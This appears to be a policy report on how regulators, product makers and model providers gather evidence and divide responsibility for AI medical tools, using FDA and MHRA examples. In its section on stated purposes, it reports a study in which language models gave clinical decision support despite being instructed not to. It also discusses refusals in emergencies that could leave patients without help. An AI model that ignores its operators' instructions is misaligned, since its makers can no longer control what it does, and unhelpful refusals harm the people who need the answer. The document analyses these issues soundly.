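| A clumsy sentence | 1 in 20 | 60 |
| A wrong detail that couldn't affect treatment | 1 in 100 | 300 |
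| A wrong dose in the filed record | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| An error that kills a patient | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

Nobody will check 30 million notes before launch, so for the worst harms, the maker has to argue from the steps that lead to the harm or add a control that testers can examine more completely. For example, a simple program could block any dose above the maximum in a drug database. Because the database is finite, testers could try every entry, which they could never do with everything a model might write. The program wouldn't stop all fatal errors, but it would address one cause without requiring tests on millions of notes.

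Neither of the FDA's axes measures how many people use a product. If *N* is the number of uses a year and society will accept at most *H* serious harms from them, the rate can't exceed *H*/*N*, and a test without failures needs:

*n* = 3*N*/*H*

A product with a hundred times as many users needs a hundred times as many trials to show that the total harm is below the same number. *N* can be very large. For example, 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. If each asked one question, and one answer in a million led to a serious injury, 230 people would be seriously injured each week. The developer would have to check 3 million answers to show that the rate was no higher than one in a million.

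It is debatable whether regulators should limit the total in this way. Each user faces the same risk however popular the product is, and the benefits grow with the number of users too, so a fixed limit on total harm would restrict the products that help the most people most. The better reason to demand more evidence for a widely used product is that a test costs the same however many people later use the product. Checking another 10,000 notes may be too expensive for a tool used in three clinics but trivial for one used in 3,000, where finding a fault early would also spare far more patients.

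### Evidence before and after launch

Waymo drove most of its 271 million miles while carrying paying passengers. It uses a safety case to decide whether a version is safe enough to release, then uses the crash record to check that decision. Similarly, the FDA is considering whether it should sometimes accept more uncertainty about a medical device's benefits and risks before launch if the maker monitors the device more closely afterwards.

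Wilson Sonsini describes three forms of monitoring. The maker could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and whenever the underlying model changes. Independent clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs. Or the maker could watch for drift, a gradual change in performance as patients, data or software change.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices through the FDA, argues strongly for the trade. A pre-launch study tests one version of the product on one group of patients, months before anyone uses it, and can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring continues as the product changes and can reveal failures nobody predicted. Innolitics would profit from lighter pre-launch requirements, but the British evidence supports part of its case. MHRA concluded from its sandbox that controlled tests don't adequately reproduce real use, as the TORTUS results suggested,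 and that companies should design their monitoring before launch. But it wanted monitoring to complement good pre-launch evidence, not replace it.

The main argument against the trade is that monitoring finds an error only after it has happened, often many times. If clinicians review a random share *r* of a tool's notes and recognise every wrong dose, an average of 1/*r* wrong doses will enter the record by the time they find the first one. If they review one note in 100, the average is 100 wrong doses, which a group of hospitals that files two a week would reach in about a year. If an update made the tool ten times worse, the reviewers would find the first wrong dose after about five weeks, but the average would still be 100. They can lower it only by reviewing more notes or by choosing the riskiest ones to review.

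Waiting for evidence from real use suits errors that are mild or easy to reverse and that somebody will notice quickly. Makers can learn that a tool writes badly from a hundred clumsy sentences with little harm done, but after a hundred wrong doses some patients may never recover. Waiting is a poor way to deal with severe and hidden errors, but makers are tempted to do it because these errors need the most trials.

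Small patient numbers also limit what a clinic can show. The British sandbox included Eye2Gene, a tool for detecting genetic eye diseases, which are rare. If a clinic saw 60 such patients a year and the tool made no mistakes, the clinic could still say only that the error rate was below about 1 in 20. In a very large deployment, even changes too small to matter to any patient can be statistically significant. MHRA therefore wants companies to set their thresholds by clinical importance as well as statistical significance.

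Monitoring also needs complete records of both failures and use. IIHS could calculate a crash rate for Waymo because the company volunteers its driverless mileage, which companies don't have to disclose. According to Infobae, the institute's president, David Harkey, considers current data collection inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. If a regulator accepted less evidence before launch and didn't require such records afterwards, it could have too little evidence at both stages.

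Lenz thinks the FDA may also need new legal authority to carry out its ideas for controls after launch. She says the agency has offered this kind of trade before, for devices whose effectiveness was still in question, but in her experience has been reluctant to make it.

A gradual launch would capture much of the benefit with less risk. A hospital group could begin with 300 notes and have someone check them all. If none contained a wrong dose, the rate would be below about 1 in 100, so the next 300 notes should contain no more than about three wrong doses on average. The group could keep doubling the total, to 600, 1,200 and so on, as long as the checks found no wrong doses. It would reach 30,000 checked notes after about seven doublings. The number of patients at risk would grow only as fast as the evidence, but somebody would have to pay for all the checking, and an update to the model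 partway through would weaken the earlier results.

### When people stop checking

The doctor's own check is the part of the safety argument that most needs evidence from after launch, because she can become less careful as she comes to trust the tool. The MHRA therefore warns against treating human review as a fixed safety control.

If a tool writes a wrong dose in one of every 1,000 drafts, a doctor who files 100 notes with doses a week will get one about every ten weeks. To catch it, she has to read the other 999 just as carefully, even though skimming those would have no consequences for her.

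Planting errors in draft notes can measure a doctor's attention, provided the software removes them before she files the note. But small tests are imprecise. If doctors find 27 of 30 planted errors, they match the nine in ten that the safety case requires, but their true miss rate could still be almost one in four. A hospital can get a better estimate by repeating the test every month and combining recent results, though a slow decline will take longer to show up. The MHRA also advises looking at the type and severity of the errors that people might miss, since a doctor may still notice odd wording long after she has stopped checking the numbers.

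The British sandbox considered two ways human review can shrink. The maker of DeepX AI, which helps to sort skin lesions by urgency, explored whether a plan agreed in advance could gradually reduce how many of the tool's outputs clinicians confirm. For Safe Summarisation, NHS England's tool for summarising a hospital stay at discharge, the concern was that staff would read less as they got used to good summaries.

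In the first case, a regulator can ask for more evidence before each stage. If a hospital removed doctors from the consultation writer's process, the tool would have to meet the limit of one wrong dose in 10,000 by itself, and the maker would need 30,000 drafts in a row without a wrong dose instead of 3,000. In the second case, patients face the same risk because doctors no longer read the drafts, but the maker still has evidence from only 3,000 drafts.

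## Do stated purposes, disclaimers and contracts limit what a provider answers for?

Medical device law sets how much evidence a medical device needs, but whether a product counts as one depends largely on what its maker says it is for. A company can therefore change its legal duties by changing how its website describes the product's purpose. It can also warn users that the product makes mistakes, or have its customers agree to take responsibility for them. Some of this wording does shift responsibility, but much of it has less effect than it appears to.

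### How a stated purpose brings a product under device law

Under British law, a product counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or predicting a disease. The MHRA looks for the intended purpose in the product's labelling, instructions and promotional material.

Suppose two companies sell identical software that reads blood test results. One advertises that it "screens for anaemia", and the other that it "helps you understand your results". The first has plainly claimed a medical purpose, but the second can argue that it hasn't. Delegates at the British workshop on intended purpose listed words that tend to imply a medical purpose, including the verbs "diagnose", "screen", "assess" and "prescribe" and nouns such as "disease" and "disorder". They added that no single word is decisive.

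The difference also matters after launch, because a maker whose product isn't a device has no duty under the medical device regulations to monitor it in use. If both companies' software starts to misread results from one laboratory, the first company must have a system for detecting the problem, while the second can wait for complaints.

Regulators have good reasons to start from the purpose a maker states for its product. People use search engines, spreadsheets and kitchen scales to manage illnesses, and no regulator could examine everything a patient might find useful. A rule based on intended purpose also lets a company work out its obligations before it has any users.

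The weakness of a stated purpose is that the company writes it. MHRA reports that members of its expert committee pointed out that nobody verifies the intended purpose statement of a Class I device when it enters the market. They suggested publishing these statements alongside the registration, so that a hospital or competitor could at least compare them with the product. Workshop delegates also worried that companies promote Class I registration as if it were a mark of quality.

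A rule that depends on claims is also harsher on companies that claim more for their products. *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies*, a 2024 article, describes chatbots on the EU market that claim to give patients medical advice, and says their sale is likely illegal because they hadn't gone through any of the strict approval processes for devices. A general chatbot might give the same advice without claiming to. According to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, general-purpose models come with statements that people shouldn't use them for clinical decisions, yet the public increasingly uses them for decisions about health.

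### Whether ChatGPT Health is a medical device

American law has a similar starting point but lets the regulator consider more evidence. Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), a commentary by two students connected with Harvard Law School, explains that the FDA can infer a product's intended use from any relevant source, including the product's design, the circumstances in which the company distributes it, and the company's knowledge of how customers use it.

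The students apply this to ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI describes as not intended for diagnosis or treatment. They argue that a single function can bring a product under the FDA's authority, even if the product has several, and that the company's own description doesn't settle what that function is for. In their view, people will certainly ask the chatbot about a lingering cough or a suspicious blemish to save the time and cost of seeing a doctor, and if OpenAI hasn't built in anything to stop them, that omission is a design choice and therefore evidence of what OpenAI intends.

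The last step is too broad, because it would also make an office assistant a medical device if nothing prevented it from answering an employee's question about a blemish. The students have better evidence in the features that distinguish ChatGPT Health from a general office assistant. OpenAI put "Health" in the name, invited people to connect their medical records, and offers to help them understand test results. It also knows how many people ask ChatGPT about health, because it publishes the figure.

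Their commentary is advocacy, and the FDA hasn't adopted its conclusion. The students write that the agency leaves chatbots unregulated. They also assert that ChatGPT Health lacks real safeguards, but they didn't test it. They are right, though, that the sentence "not intended for diagnosis" can't settle the matter alone, because American law allows the FDA to compare that sentence with the product.

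The statutory definition of a device includes components, so a model sold specifically for diagnosing skin cancer might itself be a device, even if another company built the app. A general model is much harder to fit into the definition because its provider can say that it intends no particular medical use. Keeping a model general therefore gives the provider a legal advantage as well as a commercial one.

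### Judging a product by what it does

The British workshop provides limited but useful evidence of how people judge these products. When participants discussed intended purpose in the abstract, they treated disclaimers and specific wording as meaningful signs of whether something was a medical device. They then assessed concrete scenarios that described the product's functions, its users' experience and the clinical setting, and relied far more on how the product worked than on its label.

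The shift occurred in a discussion among invited delegates, not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that a committee may accept a company's intended purpose statement too easily if that is all it sees. The committee should therefore see the product in use as well.

One distinction the delegates drew does poorly on this test. They thought that "You have this disease" would probably make a product a medical device, whereas "You may have this disease" would not, because it left the decision with the user. The difference matters when a doctor reads the sentence, but a frightened patient may act on either version, since both name a disease he hadn't thought of. A maker could also have its software add "may" to every answer, which would change its legal position without changing what patients do.

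The MHRA notes that a statement can also direct what someone does without naming a disease. A woman who reads that her haemoglobin is low and that she could take iron tablets for three months will probably do the same as one who reads that she has iron deficiency anaemia.

### How Numan's wellness coach came to look medical

Numan, a British digital healthcare company, offers an AI health coach called Nu and uses a second system, Aegis, to monitor Nu's conversations. The company positions Nu as a wellness tool, not a medical device. It wanted to add personalised explanations of blood test results, and asked at what point this would make Nu a medical device.

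The delegates had no difficulty with general guidance on diet, movement and habits. But the coach looked to them like a medical device when it combined clinician-reviewed blood results, a long-term memory of the user, and advice tailored to a condition, all within a clinical service, even though each feature was low-risk by itself.

A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. In January the coach recommends foods that contain iron, as a magazine might. In March it gains access to blood tests and explains what haemoglobin is. In June it gains a memory. By September it can write, "Your haemoglobin has fallen at each of your last three tests, and the fall began when you started treatment." The coach is now monitoring a patient on medication, even though the product's description hasn't changed and the message doesn't name a disease.

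A rule based on purpose is especially hard to apply to memory features. MHRA notes that the same software can store a user's symptoms to personalise the conversation or to monitor a condition. The regulator may not learn that the use has shifted until many people have the product.

Companies usually review features one at a time, as they add them. A product with five features has ten possible pairs, and 26 combinations of two or more:

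2⁵ − 5 − 1 = 26

Five reviews of single features would cover none of the 26 combinations. Most combinations will be harmless, and nobody needs to study them all, but somebody should periodically assess the whole product. The MHRA considers whole-product reviews more reliable than reviews of individual additions. It also accepts that companies need clearer guidance on what an effective review involves and what they must do about the results.

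The Numan case is partly reassuring for a model provider. The product maker added the blood tests, the clinical service and the tailored advice, so it makes sense that the product maker would have a device maker's duties. The provider's position would be weaker if it had supplied the memory as a standard feature and switched it on without telling its customers.

### "Talk to your doctor"

An output's place on the FDA's proposed risk grid depends partly on how strongly it directs people to act. Hall Render reports that the agency sees this as a matter of degree. An output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or focused on an action, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive.

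Hall Render presents the last point as something the FDA notes, while Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) presents it as a question the agency is still considering for products that patients use. Crowell & Moring's more cautious reading fits a discussion paper better.

The idea is sound whatever its status. Suppose a man with chest pain asks a chatbot for advice and reads, "This sounds like heartburn. Try an antacid, and talk to your doctor if it continues." Talking to a doctor if the pain continues is good advice for heartburn. But if he is having a heart attack, that advice doesn't correct the reassurance, and "if it continues" gives him a reason to wait.

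Disclaimers can still be useful when they ask for a check that the reader can make. A tool that writes consultation notes might show the message "Check every dose against what you said to the patient." The doctor can do this in seconds because she was in the room. "This note may contain errors" is true but doesn't tell her what to check. A patient who reads "Check this answer with a reliable source" may not be able to tell which sources are reliable, and he may be using the chatbot because he has no doctor to ask.

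The FDA already applies a similar idea to clinical decision support, which is software that helps professionals make decisions about patients. To remain unregulated, such software must, among other things, let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation. Arnold & Porter reports that the agency sees a parallel with its new question of whether users know enough to evaluate an output themselves, though the policy and the discussion paper don't match precisely. On this approach, a warning to check the answer matters only if the user is able to check it.

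The FDA is also considering tools that interpret laboratory samples or signals from the body, whose output even a professional may be unable to verify. A doctor can check a note against her memory of a conversation, but she can't tell by looking at a patient whether the software calculated his heart rhythm correctly. Crowell & Moring reports that the agency may rate the consequences of errors in these tools as more serious, even though the tools only provide information.

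However, the discussion paper applies only to functions that are already medical devices, so it can't bring a product under device law. The FDA may therefore disregard a disclaimer when it assesses a device's risk, but the maker's stated purpose still strongly influences whether the agency assesses the product at all. Crowell & Moring advises companies that have classified their tools as outside the FDA's jurisdiction to reconsider, particularly if a documentation tool also generates clinical content or an "educational" tool could foreseeably direct a patient to act.

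### When the model ignores the stated purpose

A product maker can turn its stated purpose into an instruction to the model, such as "Do not give diagnoses or recommend treatment." Unlike a disclaimer, this instruction is supposed to change the model's output. In a 2025 study, Gary Weissman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues tested whether it does by simulating how a clinician might use two language models. According to Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, both models gave the kind of decision support that would normally come from a medical device, even when the researchers directed them not to.

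They did this most often in simulated emergencies. As of 2024, US law exempted software that supports professionals' decisions from device regulation only if its advice wasn't urgent, among other conditions. A company that relied on an instruction to keep its product exempt would therefore be most likely to fail in the cases where regulators most want oversight.

The problem is better described as a mismatch between the company's description and the product than as wrong behaviour by the models. If someone describes a patient who has stopped breathing and a model answers "I can't give medical advice", it has followed its instructions, but the patient may die as a result. Newer models may follow such instructions more reliably, and a simulation of two models is weak evidence of how often this behaviour occurs in hospitals. But TORTUS's real notes also contained statements outside its purpose,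 and its maker came to regard disclaimers as passive controls that don't stop a model from producing such statements.

Workshop delegates wanted makers to use technical guardrails instead. A maker could restrict answers to a list of permitted uses, disable diagnostic output in tools that aren't meant for clinicians, or send users to a professional when they describe something dangerous. Each guardrail changes what the product does, and a tester can check whether it works.

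The delegates also saw a problem with this, because if a careful company blocks diagnostic answers, its users may move to a general chatbot that gives them. In an invented example, 10,000 people use a regulated health app that refuses to interpret symptoms, and 3,000 ask a general chatbot instead. The maker has kept the app within its intended purpose, but those 3,000 people now get their answers from a product that no device regulator has assessed. The refusals would make patients safer only if most of the people who were refused an answer either went to a doctor or did without an answer they would have misused.

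The delegates proposed that unregulated models should stop giving medical advice, so that patients would rely on regulated products. This would remove the careful company's disadvantage, but it would also take health information away from people who have no doctor or regulated app. The delegates' trouble with the word "anaemic" suggests that it would also be hard to define which advice models must refuse to give.

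Under a milder proposal, the maker of a product that comes close to being a medical device would publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why the product isn't one and how the maker stops it from gradually becoming one. The MHRA couldn't enforce these statements, since it has no authority over products that aren't devices. But a hospital could ask for one before buying, and refuse a product whose maker relied only on a disclaimer.

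### What the providers' usage terms forbid

Model providers also publish rules on how customers may use their models. In June 2026, OpenAI prohibited customers from building or offering tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Customers also may not state or imply that the AI holds professional credentials.

An earlier version more broadly prohibited the "provision" of such advice and named legal and medical advice as examples. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* reports that many users wrongly took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering their health questions. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* explains that people could still ask the model for medical advice, and that the change was essentially an attempt to limit liability for the answers. The newer wording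 makes more sense because it addresses companies that build tools for other people, not a patient asking about his own rash.

Nothing in the newer clause defines "appropriate involvement". It might mean that a doctor reads every answer, or that a doctor approved the design once. For a chatbot that gives 50,000 answers a day, the two readings are very far apart. If a doctor needs one minute per answer, reading them all takes:

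50,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 833 hours a day

That would take about 104 doctors working eight-hour shifts. A start-up can't afford this, so it will choose the weaker reading and hope OpenAI agrees.

The clause looks odd beside OpenAI's own ChatGPT Health, which explains people's test results without a doctor reading the answer. A start-up that built the same product on OpenAI's model would at least have to worry about breaching the clause. OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT Health provides information, not advice that needs a licence. The start-up could make the same argument, but OpenAI would decide whether to accept it.

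There is a fair argument for treating OpenAI's own chatbot differently from a start-up's product, because OpenAI can test and monitor its chatbot but knows little about the start-up's prompts, data or users. But that would justify requiring testing and monitoring, which a competent start-up could do. Requiring a licensed professional to be present is a different condition, which OpenAI doesn't impose on each answer from its own chatbot.

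Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides its *Usage Policy* into general prohibitions for everyone, extra requirements for uses with a high risk of harm to individuals, and guidelines for certain products such as consumer chatbots. The policy doesn't ban any industry outright. In a version it has since replaced, Anthropic required a qualified professional to review any content from high-risk uses before it reached consumers, and told its business customers, "Your business is responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness of that information."

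Anthropic's *Usage policy update* clarifies that the high-risk requirements, including human oversight and telling people they are dealing with AI, apply only when the model's output goes to consumers, not to dealings between businesses. Even if Anthropic counted medical notes as a high-risk use, a tool that drafts consultation notes for a hospital's doctors would seem to fall outside the requirements, although a wrong dose in a draft can injure a patient who never sees the software.

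This may be a sensible division of labour, because the hospital already employs a qualified professional to read the draft. But the safety argument then depends on a check that the model provider no longer requires, so the product maker has to get the hospital to provide it.

### Who bears the loss

Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes terms like these as a way for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to shift liability to users. Brenda Leong, a lawyer at ZwillGen, told Bloomberg that people have some responsibility to understand that the machine is "definitely not your lawyer, your doctor, or your financial adviser".

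How well the terms protect a provider depends on who was hurt and what that person agreed to. A patient who uses a chatbot at home accepts its terms when he opens an account. If he is injured, the provider can point to a warning he was given, but his country's consumer and liability law determines whether a court would hold him to it. A patient whose doctor uses an AI tool to write consultation notes hasn't agreed to the provider's terms, and probably doesn't know which model drafted her note. A contract normally binds only the parties to it.

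Contracts have a clearer effect on how companies divide a loss among themselves. Suppose the model writes "fifty" instead of "fifteen", the doctor misses the error, and a court orders the hospital to pay the patient £500,000. The hospital's contract allows it to recover that sum from the product maker. The product maker has accepted terms that make it responsible for everything the model writes, so it can recover nothing from the model provider.

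If the product maker can pay, the terms have moved the whole loss to it from the provider. If it has only £100,000 and goes bankrupt, the hospital bears the other £400,000, so the terms have moved most of the loss to a hospital that never agreed to them. The patient still gets her money because the hospital can pay. If the chain had ended with a small company instead of a hospital, as it might with a health app, she could win her case and still receive very little.

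A provider can reasonably use a contract to make the product maker responsible for testing how the parts work together, because the product maker chooses the transcripts, the prompts and the customers, and nobody else can run those tests. The same clause is much less reasonable when it covers a fault the provider introduced in an unannounced update, because the product maker had no chance to find the fault before patients were exposed to it.

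A product maker could ask for narrower wording that makes it answer for errors in the version it tested and makes the provider answer for errors that first appeared in an unannounced change. Each company would then have a reason to do the work it controls. Hall Render recommends that companies review their contracts for terms on versions, audits, notice of updates and responses to incidents. The main reason to set minimum terms in law is that small product makers have little bargaining power.

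Regulatory duties are harder to pass on than financial losses. If a provider promised in a contract to take full responsibility for dosage errors, the manufacturer could recover its costs from the provider, but would still have to show the FDA that the finished device was safe. A provider that voluntarily gave the FDA information about its model would not become responsible for each device that used the model by doing so.

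The effects of the wording differ enough that it is worth setting them side by side:

| Wording | Whose responsibility it can change | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| "This tool screens for anaemia" | The maker takes on the duties of a device manufacturer | The model provider's position, unless it makes the same claim |
| "Not intended for diagnosis" | The maker may stay outside device law if the product and its promotion match the statement | The regulator's freedom to look at the product itself, at least in the United States |
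| "Talk to your doctor" | Little, unless the user can act on it in time | How strongly the rest of the answer directs the user |
| "Customers must involve a licensed professional" | Moves a task from the provider to the product maker | Whether a professional really reads the answers |
| "Your business is responsible for accuracy" | Moves losses from the provider to the product maker | The rights of a patient who never agreed to it |

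A usage rule's value also depends on enforcement. Anthropic has a team that monitors for violations of its policy. When a provider finds a company selling unsupervised medical advice, it can protect patients by cutting off the company's access. If it keeps serving the company, the rule's main effect is a record that the provider knew about the use. The US FDA can count knowledge of actual use as evidence of what a company intends, so a provider that tolerates a medical use its own rules forbid could find it harder to argue that it never intended that use.

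## Can evidence reach the product maker despite trade secrets and model updates?

A contract can require a model provider to give the product maker evidence about its model. But some of that evidence may be a trade secret, and it may describe a version that the provider replaces a few months later. Medical device regulators already have a way to handle secret components and could extend it to foundation models. They have more difficulty with components that change after the product is on sale.

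### How a master file would work

FDA's *Device Master Files* explains how a supplier can share trade secrets with the agency without revealing them to its customer. A device maker often needs a part or process from another company, and the FDA has to know about it to judge the device. The other company can send the confidential information directly to the agency in a "master file." Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, gave MedTech Dive an example from medicines. The manufacturer of a gel capsule may not want to reveal its ingredients to the drug company that buys it, but the FDA needs them to assess the drug.

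In its August discussion paper, the FDA asks whether model providers could voluntarily do the same. If the consultation writer were a medical device, the process would probably go like this:

1. The model provider sends the FDA a file about the model and marks what it considers secret.
2. The FDA gives the file a number, but does not approve the model.
3. The provider gives the product maker a letter that names the product and allows the FDA to consult the file when reviewing it.
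4. The product maker includes the letter in its own application, along with its tests of the finished product.
5. The FDA's reviewer reads the application and the file together. The product maker may never see the file.

Hall Render stresses that a master file would not clear the model for any medical use. Each product maker would still have to show that its device was safe with its own settings and users. If thirty companies referred to the same file, some of their products could pass and others fail. A provider might advertise its model as "on file with the FDA", which would mean only that the agency had received a document.

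The file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, the uses it supports, its known limitations and failures, its results on healthcare tests and for different groups of patients, its guardrails, and the provider's commitments about updates. None of this would be compulsory. For existing master files, the FDA asks only for substantive information that could reasonably count as secret, and has no specific content requirements beyond that. A provider could therefore describe the architecture at length and leave out the error rates. An incomplete or inaccurate file can harm the product maker's application, even though the product maker was not allowed to check it.

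### Managing a risk without reading about it

A drug company can manage without the recipe for a capsule because it can measure how quickly the capsule dissolves. A product maker can likewise measure how often a model gets doses wrong, but it may not think of every test it needs. Suppose a master file records that the model sometimes drops the word "not" in consultations longer than 40 minutes, so that "not taking warfarin" becomes "taking warfarin". The product maker could prevent this error by splitting long transcripts, but it has tested only ten-minute consultations, and only the provider and the reviewer know about the error.

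The reviewer could hint at the problem by asking the product maker, "How does your tool perform in consultations longer than 40 minutes?" That would lead the maker to the right test without revealing the master file. Specialty Fabrics Review (2019), a textile industry magazine, tells suppliers of medical fabrics that a reviewer may ask the device maker questions the master file doesn't answer. To ask the right question, though, the reviewer would have to spot one line in a long document and realise that it mattered for this product.

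A master file helps only while the FDA is reviewing an application. The provider might discover a fault in the model a year later and add it to the file. The FDA explains in its instructions on master files for biological products that it ordinarily doesn't review such amendments independently, and reads a file only when an application refers to it. If the agency treated files on foundation models the same way, the new entry could go unread while hospitals kept using the product.

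A product maker can therefore do without some of the file's contents, but not all of them:

| Contents of the file | Why the provider may want secrecy | What the product maker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Competitors could copy it | Usually nothing |
| Origin of the training data | Competitors could copy the selection | A general description, such as whether it included consultations with children |
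| Known failures | They are embarrassing, and attackers could exploit some of them | Every failure that could affect its product |
| Results for groups of patients | Rivals may have done better | The results, and enough about the tests to compare them with its own patients |
| Guardrails | Attackers could learn to get round them | What they block or change, but not how they detect it |
| Commitments about updates | There is little reason for secrecy | The full text, in its own contract |

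The needs in the last column mostly concern the model's behaviour, which the product maker could discover by itself with enough testing, so the provider has a weaker case for keeping this information secret than for keeping the architecture secret. Security flaws are an exception because publishing them would help attackers, but the provider could disclose them under a confidentiality agreement. A master file makes sense as a supplement to a safety manual that the product maker can read. With only a master file, the regulator would know about hazards unknown to the product maker, which is responsible for controlling them.

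Independent testing might supply some of the missing evidence. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering whether qualified third parties could maintain test sets and carry out parts of an assessment. A third party could measure a model's errors in consultation notes and share the results with every product maker, without learning how the provider trained the model. But it would find only the faults it tested for, while the provider may have thousands of customer reports.

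### Why a provider would file

In its paper, as quoted by Innolitics, the FDA acknowledges that providers have "limited incentive to disclose". Submitting a master file could also create new burdens, since the FDA may inspect the facilities of a company whose file it consults. In return, one file could support every medical product built on the model, so the provider wouldn't have to answer the same questions for each customer. Innolitics thinks some providers might publish such information to attract customers who need to get through FDA review. That is plausible for a provider with many medical customers, but a provider with few would gain little.

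There is little precedent so far. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. However, Innolitics describes an UpDoc product, cleared in December 2025, in which a language model handles the conversation but a fixed protocol determines the decisions. The two sources may be counting differently. A provider might be able to try a master file without waiting for a new policy, because Innolitics reports that FDA staff suggested the existing programme for a foundation model in 2024.

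### How an update undoes the evidence

A master file and the product maker's own tests both describe a model at one point in time. If the provider replaces the model, the consultation writer's clean run of 3,000 drafts is evidence about a model the product no longer uses. The new model will probably behave similarly, but how similarly is unknown until it is tested.

An update can also make a product worse even though the model has improved. Hall Render notes that a third-party model may determine the format of a product's output and what it refuses to do. In the earlier safety manual example, the speech recogniser's errors (one draft in 2,000) and the model's (one in 1,000) stayed within the limit of one in 1,000 only because a program that compared numbers caught half of the model's. Suppose the new model makes 20% fewer errors but writes "fifteen milligrams" where the old one wrote "15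 mg". The program finds no digits to compare and lets every draft through, so the total becomes:

1/2,000 + 0.8 × 1/1,000 = 1.3/1,000

That is 30% above the limit. The provider could truthfully announce an improvement, and its own tests would not reveal the problem because they don't include the product maker's program.

According to the MHRA, companies in its AI Airlock found that third-party foundation models could change what a product does in ways that were hard to trace to specific events. For example, a provider might adjust a filter or send some requests to a cheaper model without changing the version name its customers use.

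Regulators' rules are mostly written for changes that somebody can identify. In Britain, a device maker must decide whether a modification is significant enough to need reassessment. MHRA describes the guidance on this as fragmented and dated, and the bodies that assess devices are still working out how it applies to AI. The British monitoring rules are also written for changes in performance that are discrete and detectable. Lenz points out that US quality rules require a device maker to verify its product again after a design change, but that a generative AI product may drift without a design change. A product maker that has changed nothing itself may see no reason to test again.

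### Fixed versions and notice

Innolitics advises companies to negotiate "version pinning" with their providers, so that the product keeps using one named version of the model until the product maker chooses to switch. Pinning preserves much of the evidence, though it may not cover filters the provider runs outside the model. It also keeps the old version's faults, including any the provider has fixed in later versions.

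Sooner or later the provider will want to retire the old version, because running it for a few customers costs money. Suppose a provider offers each version for 18 months, and the product maker needs four months to test it and five to get the regulator's approval. Hospitals can then use the version for:

18 − 4 − 5 = 9 months

If the provider offered a model version for only 12 months, the product maker could use it for three, because testing would take the first nine. The product maker also needs at least nine months' notice before the old version is withdrawn, and the replacement has to be available for testing from the start of that period. With three months' notice, the consultation writer would have no approved model for six months. Three months could be more than enough for the maker of an office assistant, who can switch models in an afternoon. A provider that mostly serves such makers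 may therefore consider its notice period generous.

Once the FDA has approved a device that refers to a supplier's master file, the supplier can't withdraw its permission to use the file. This protects the product maker's right to refer to the file, but it doesn't oblige a model provider to keep the model running.

The FDA also tells suppliers with master files to notify customers before changing a product or process. Otherwise, a customer could sell a device that differs from the one the agency approved. A similar rule for foundation models would help. Innolitics lists "update notification commitments" among the information the FDA would like providers to file, and Covington says the FDA is asking how contracts and technical controls could help product makers detect and respond to a provider's updates.

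Notice has limits too. The provider has to recognise that a change matters, and a product maker told only of "improved formatting" would not take it as a warning about doses. Some security repairs also can't wait. If attackers found a way to extract patients' conversations, it would be irresponsible to leave the flaw open for nine months while product makers repeated their tests. A contract could allow immediate security repairs, as long as the provider explained what it had changed and let product makers suspend their products while they checked the change.

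### Repeating the tests

A product maker can't rely on the model provider to announce every change, so it has to look for changes itself. Hall Render describes the FDA's idea that the tests a device passes before launch could serve as a baseline, and the maker would repeat them after a change. Innolitics has proposed running a test every night to catch unannounced changes.

A nightly test can show that a model has changed much more easily than it can show that the model has become dangerous. If the same 100 transcripts suddenly produce notes that are twice as long, something has probably changed. To find out whether doses are now wrong more often, the product maker needs many more notes. Suppose it runs 200 new recorded consultations each night, all of which mention a dose, and raises an alarm if it finds at least two wrong doses:

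| Model's true error rate | Chance of an alarm on one night | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (no change) | about 2% | 57 nights |
| 1 in 500 | about 6% | 16 nights |
| 1 in 100 | about 60% | 2 nights |

The test would quickly find a tenfold increase in errors. A doubling would take 16 nights to cause an alarm, and the product maker couldn't tell from a single alarm whether anything had changed, because the test also raises one about every two months when the model hasn't changed. In the group of hospitals that normally records two wrong doses a week, about nine would be recorded during those 16 nights instead of about five. A larger test would detect the doubling sooner, but someone would have to obtain and check the extra consultations.

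The test also covers only what its designers included. If none of its consultations lasts 40 minutes, it won't detect that the new model loses the word "not" in long ones. Using the same notes for years also creates a risk that the model will be trained on the answers. Innolitics warns that a foundation model's training data can include a public benchmark without anyone noticing. The same could happen to a private test if the product maker sends it to the provider every night and their contract doesn't forbid the provider from training on it.

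The product maker also has to repeat the experiment with planted errors, because the new model's errors may be harder for doctors to spot.

### Plans for changes agreed in advance

A change control plan sets out which changes a device maker may make later and how it will test them. If the regulator agrees to the plan when it first assesses the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application. This could avoid most of the five-month review in the earlier example. Covington reports that the first such plans in the United States appeared in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. In Britain they are not yet a formal part of the rules, but the MHRA has recommended guidance on what they may contain.

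A product maker can't describe the provider's next model because it doesn't know what the model will contain. Hall Render reports that the FDA sees the same difficulty with many changes to generative AI. The plan can instead describe the tests a new model must pass. For the consultation writer, the plan might allow any new version from the same provider if it writes no wrong dose in 3,000 drafts and adds no diagnosis of its own in 300, and if doctors find all of 30 planted errors.

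Such a plan can be too strict as well as too lenient. A version that wrote a wrong dose in one draft in 2,000 would have half the error rate the limit allows, but it would fail the first of these tests nearly four times in five. The product maker could then be left with a new version it can't use and an old one the provider is about to retire. The product maker could avoid this by agreeing in advance on a larger test that allows a few errors.

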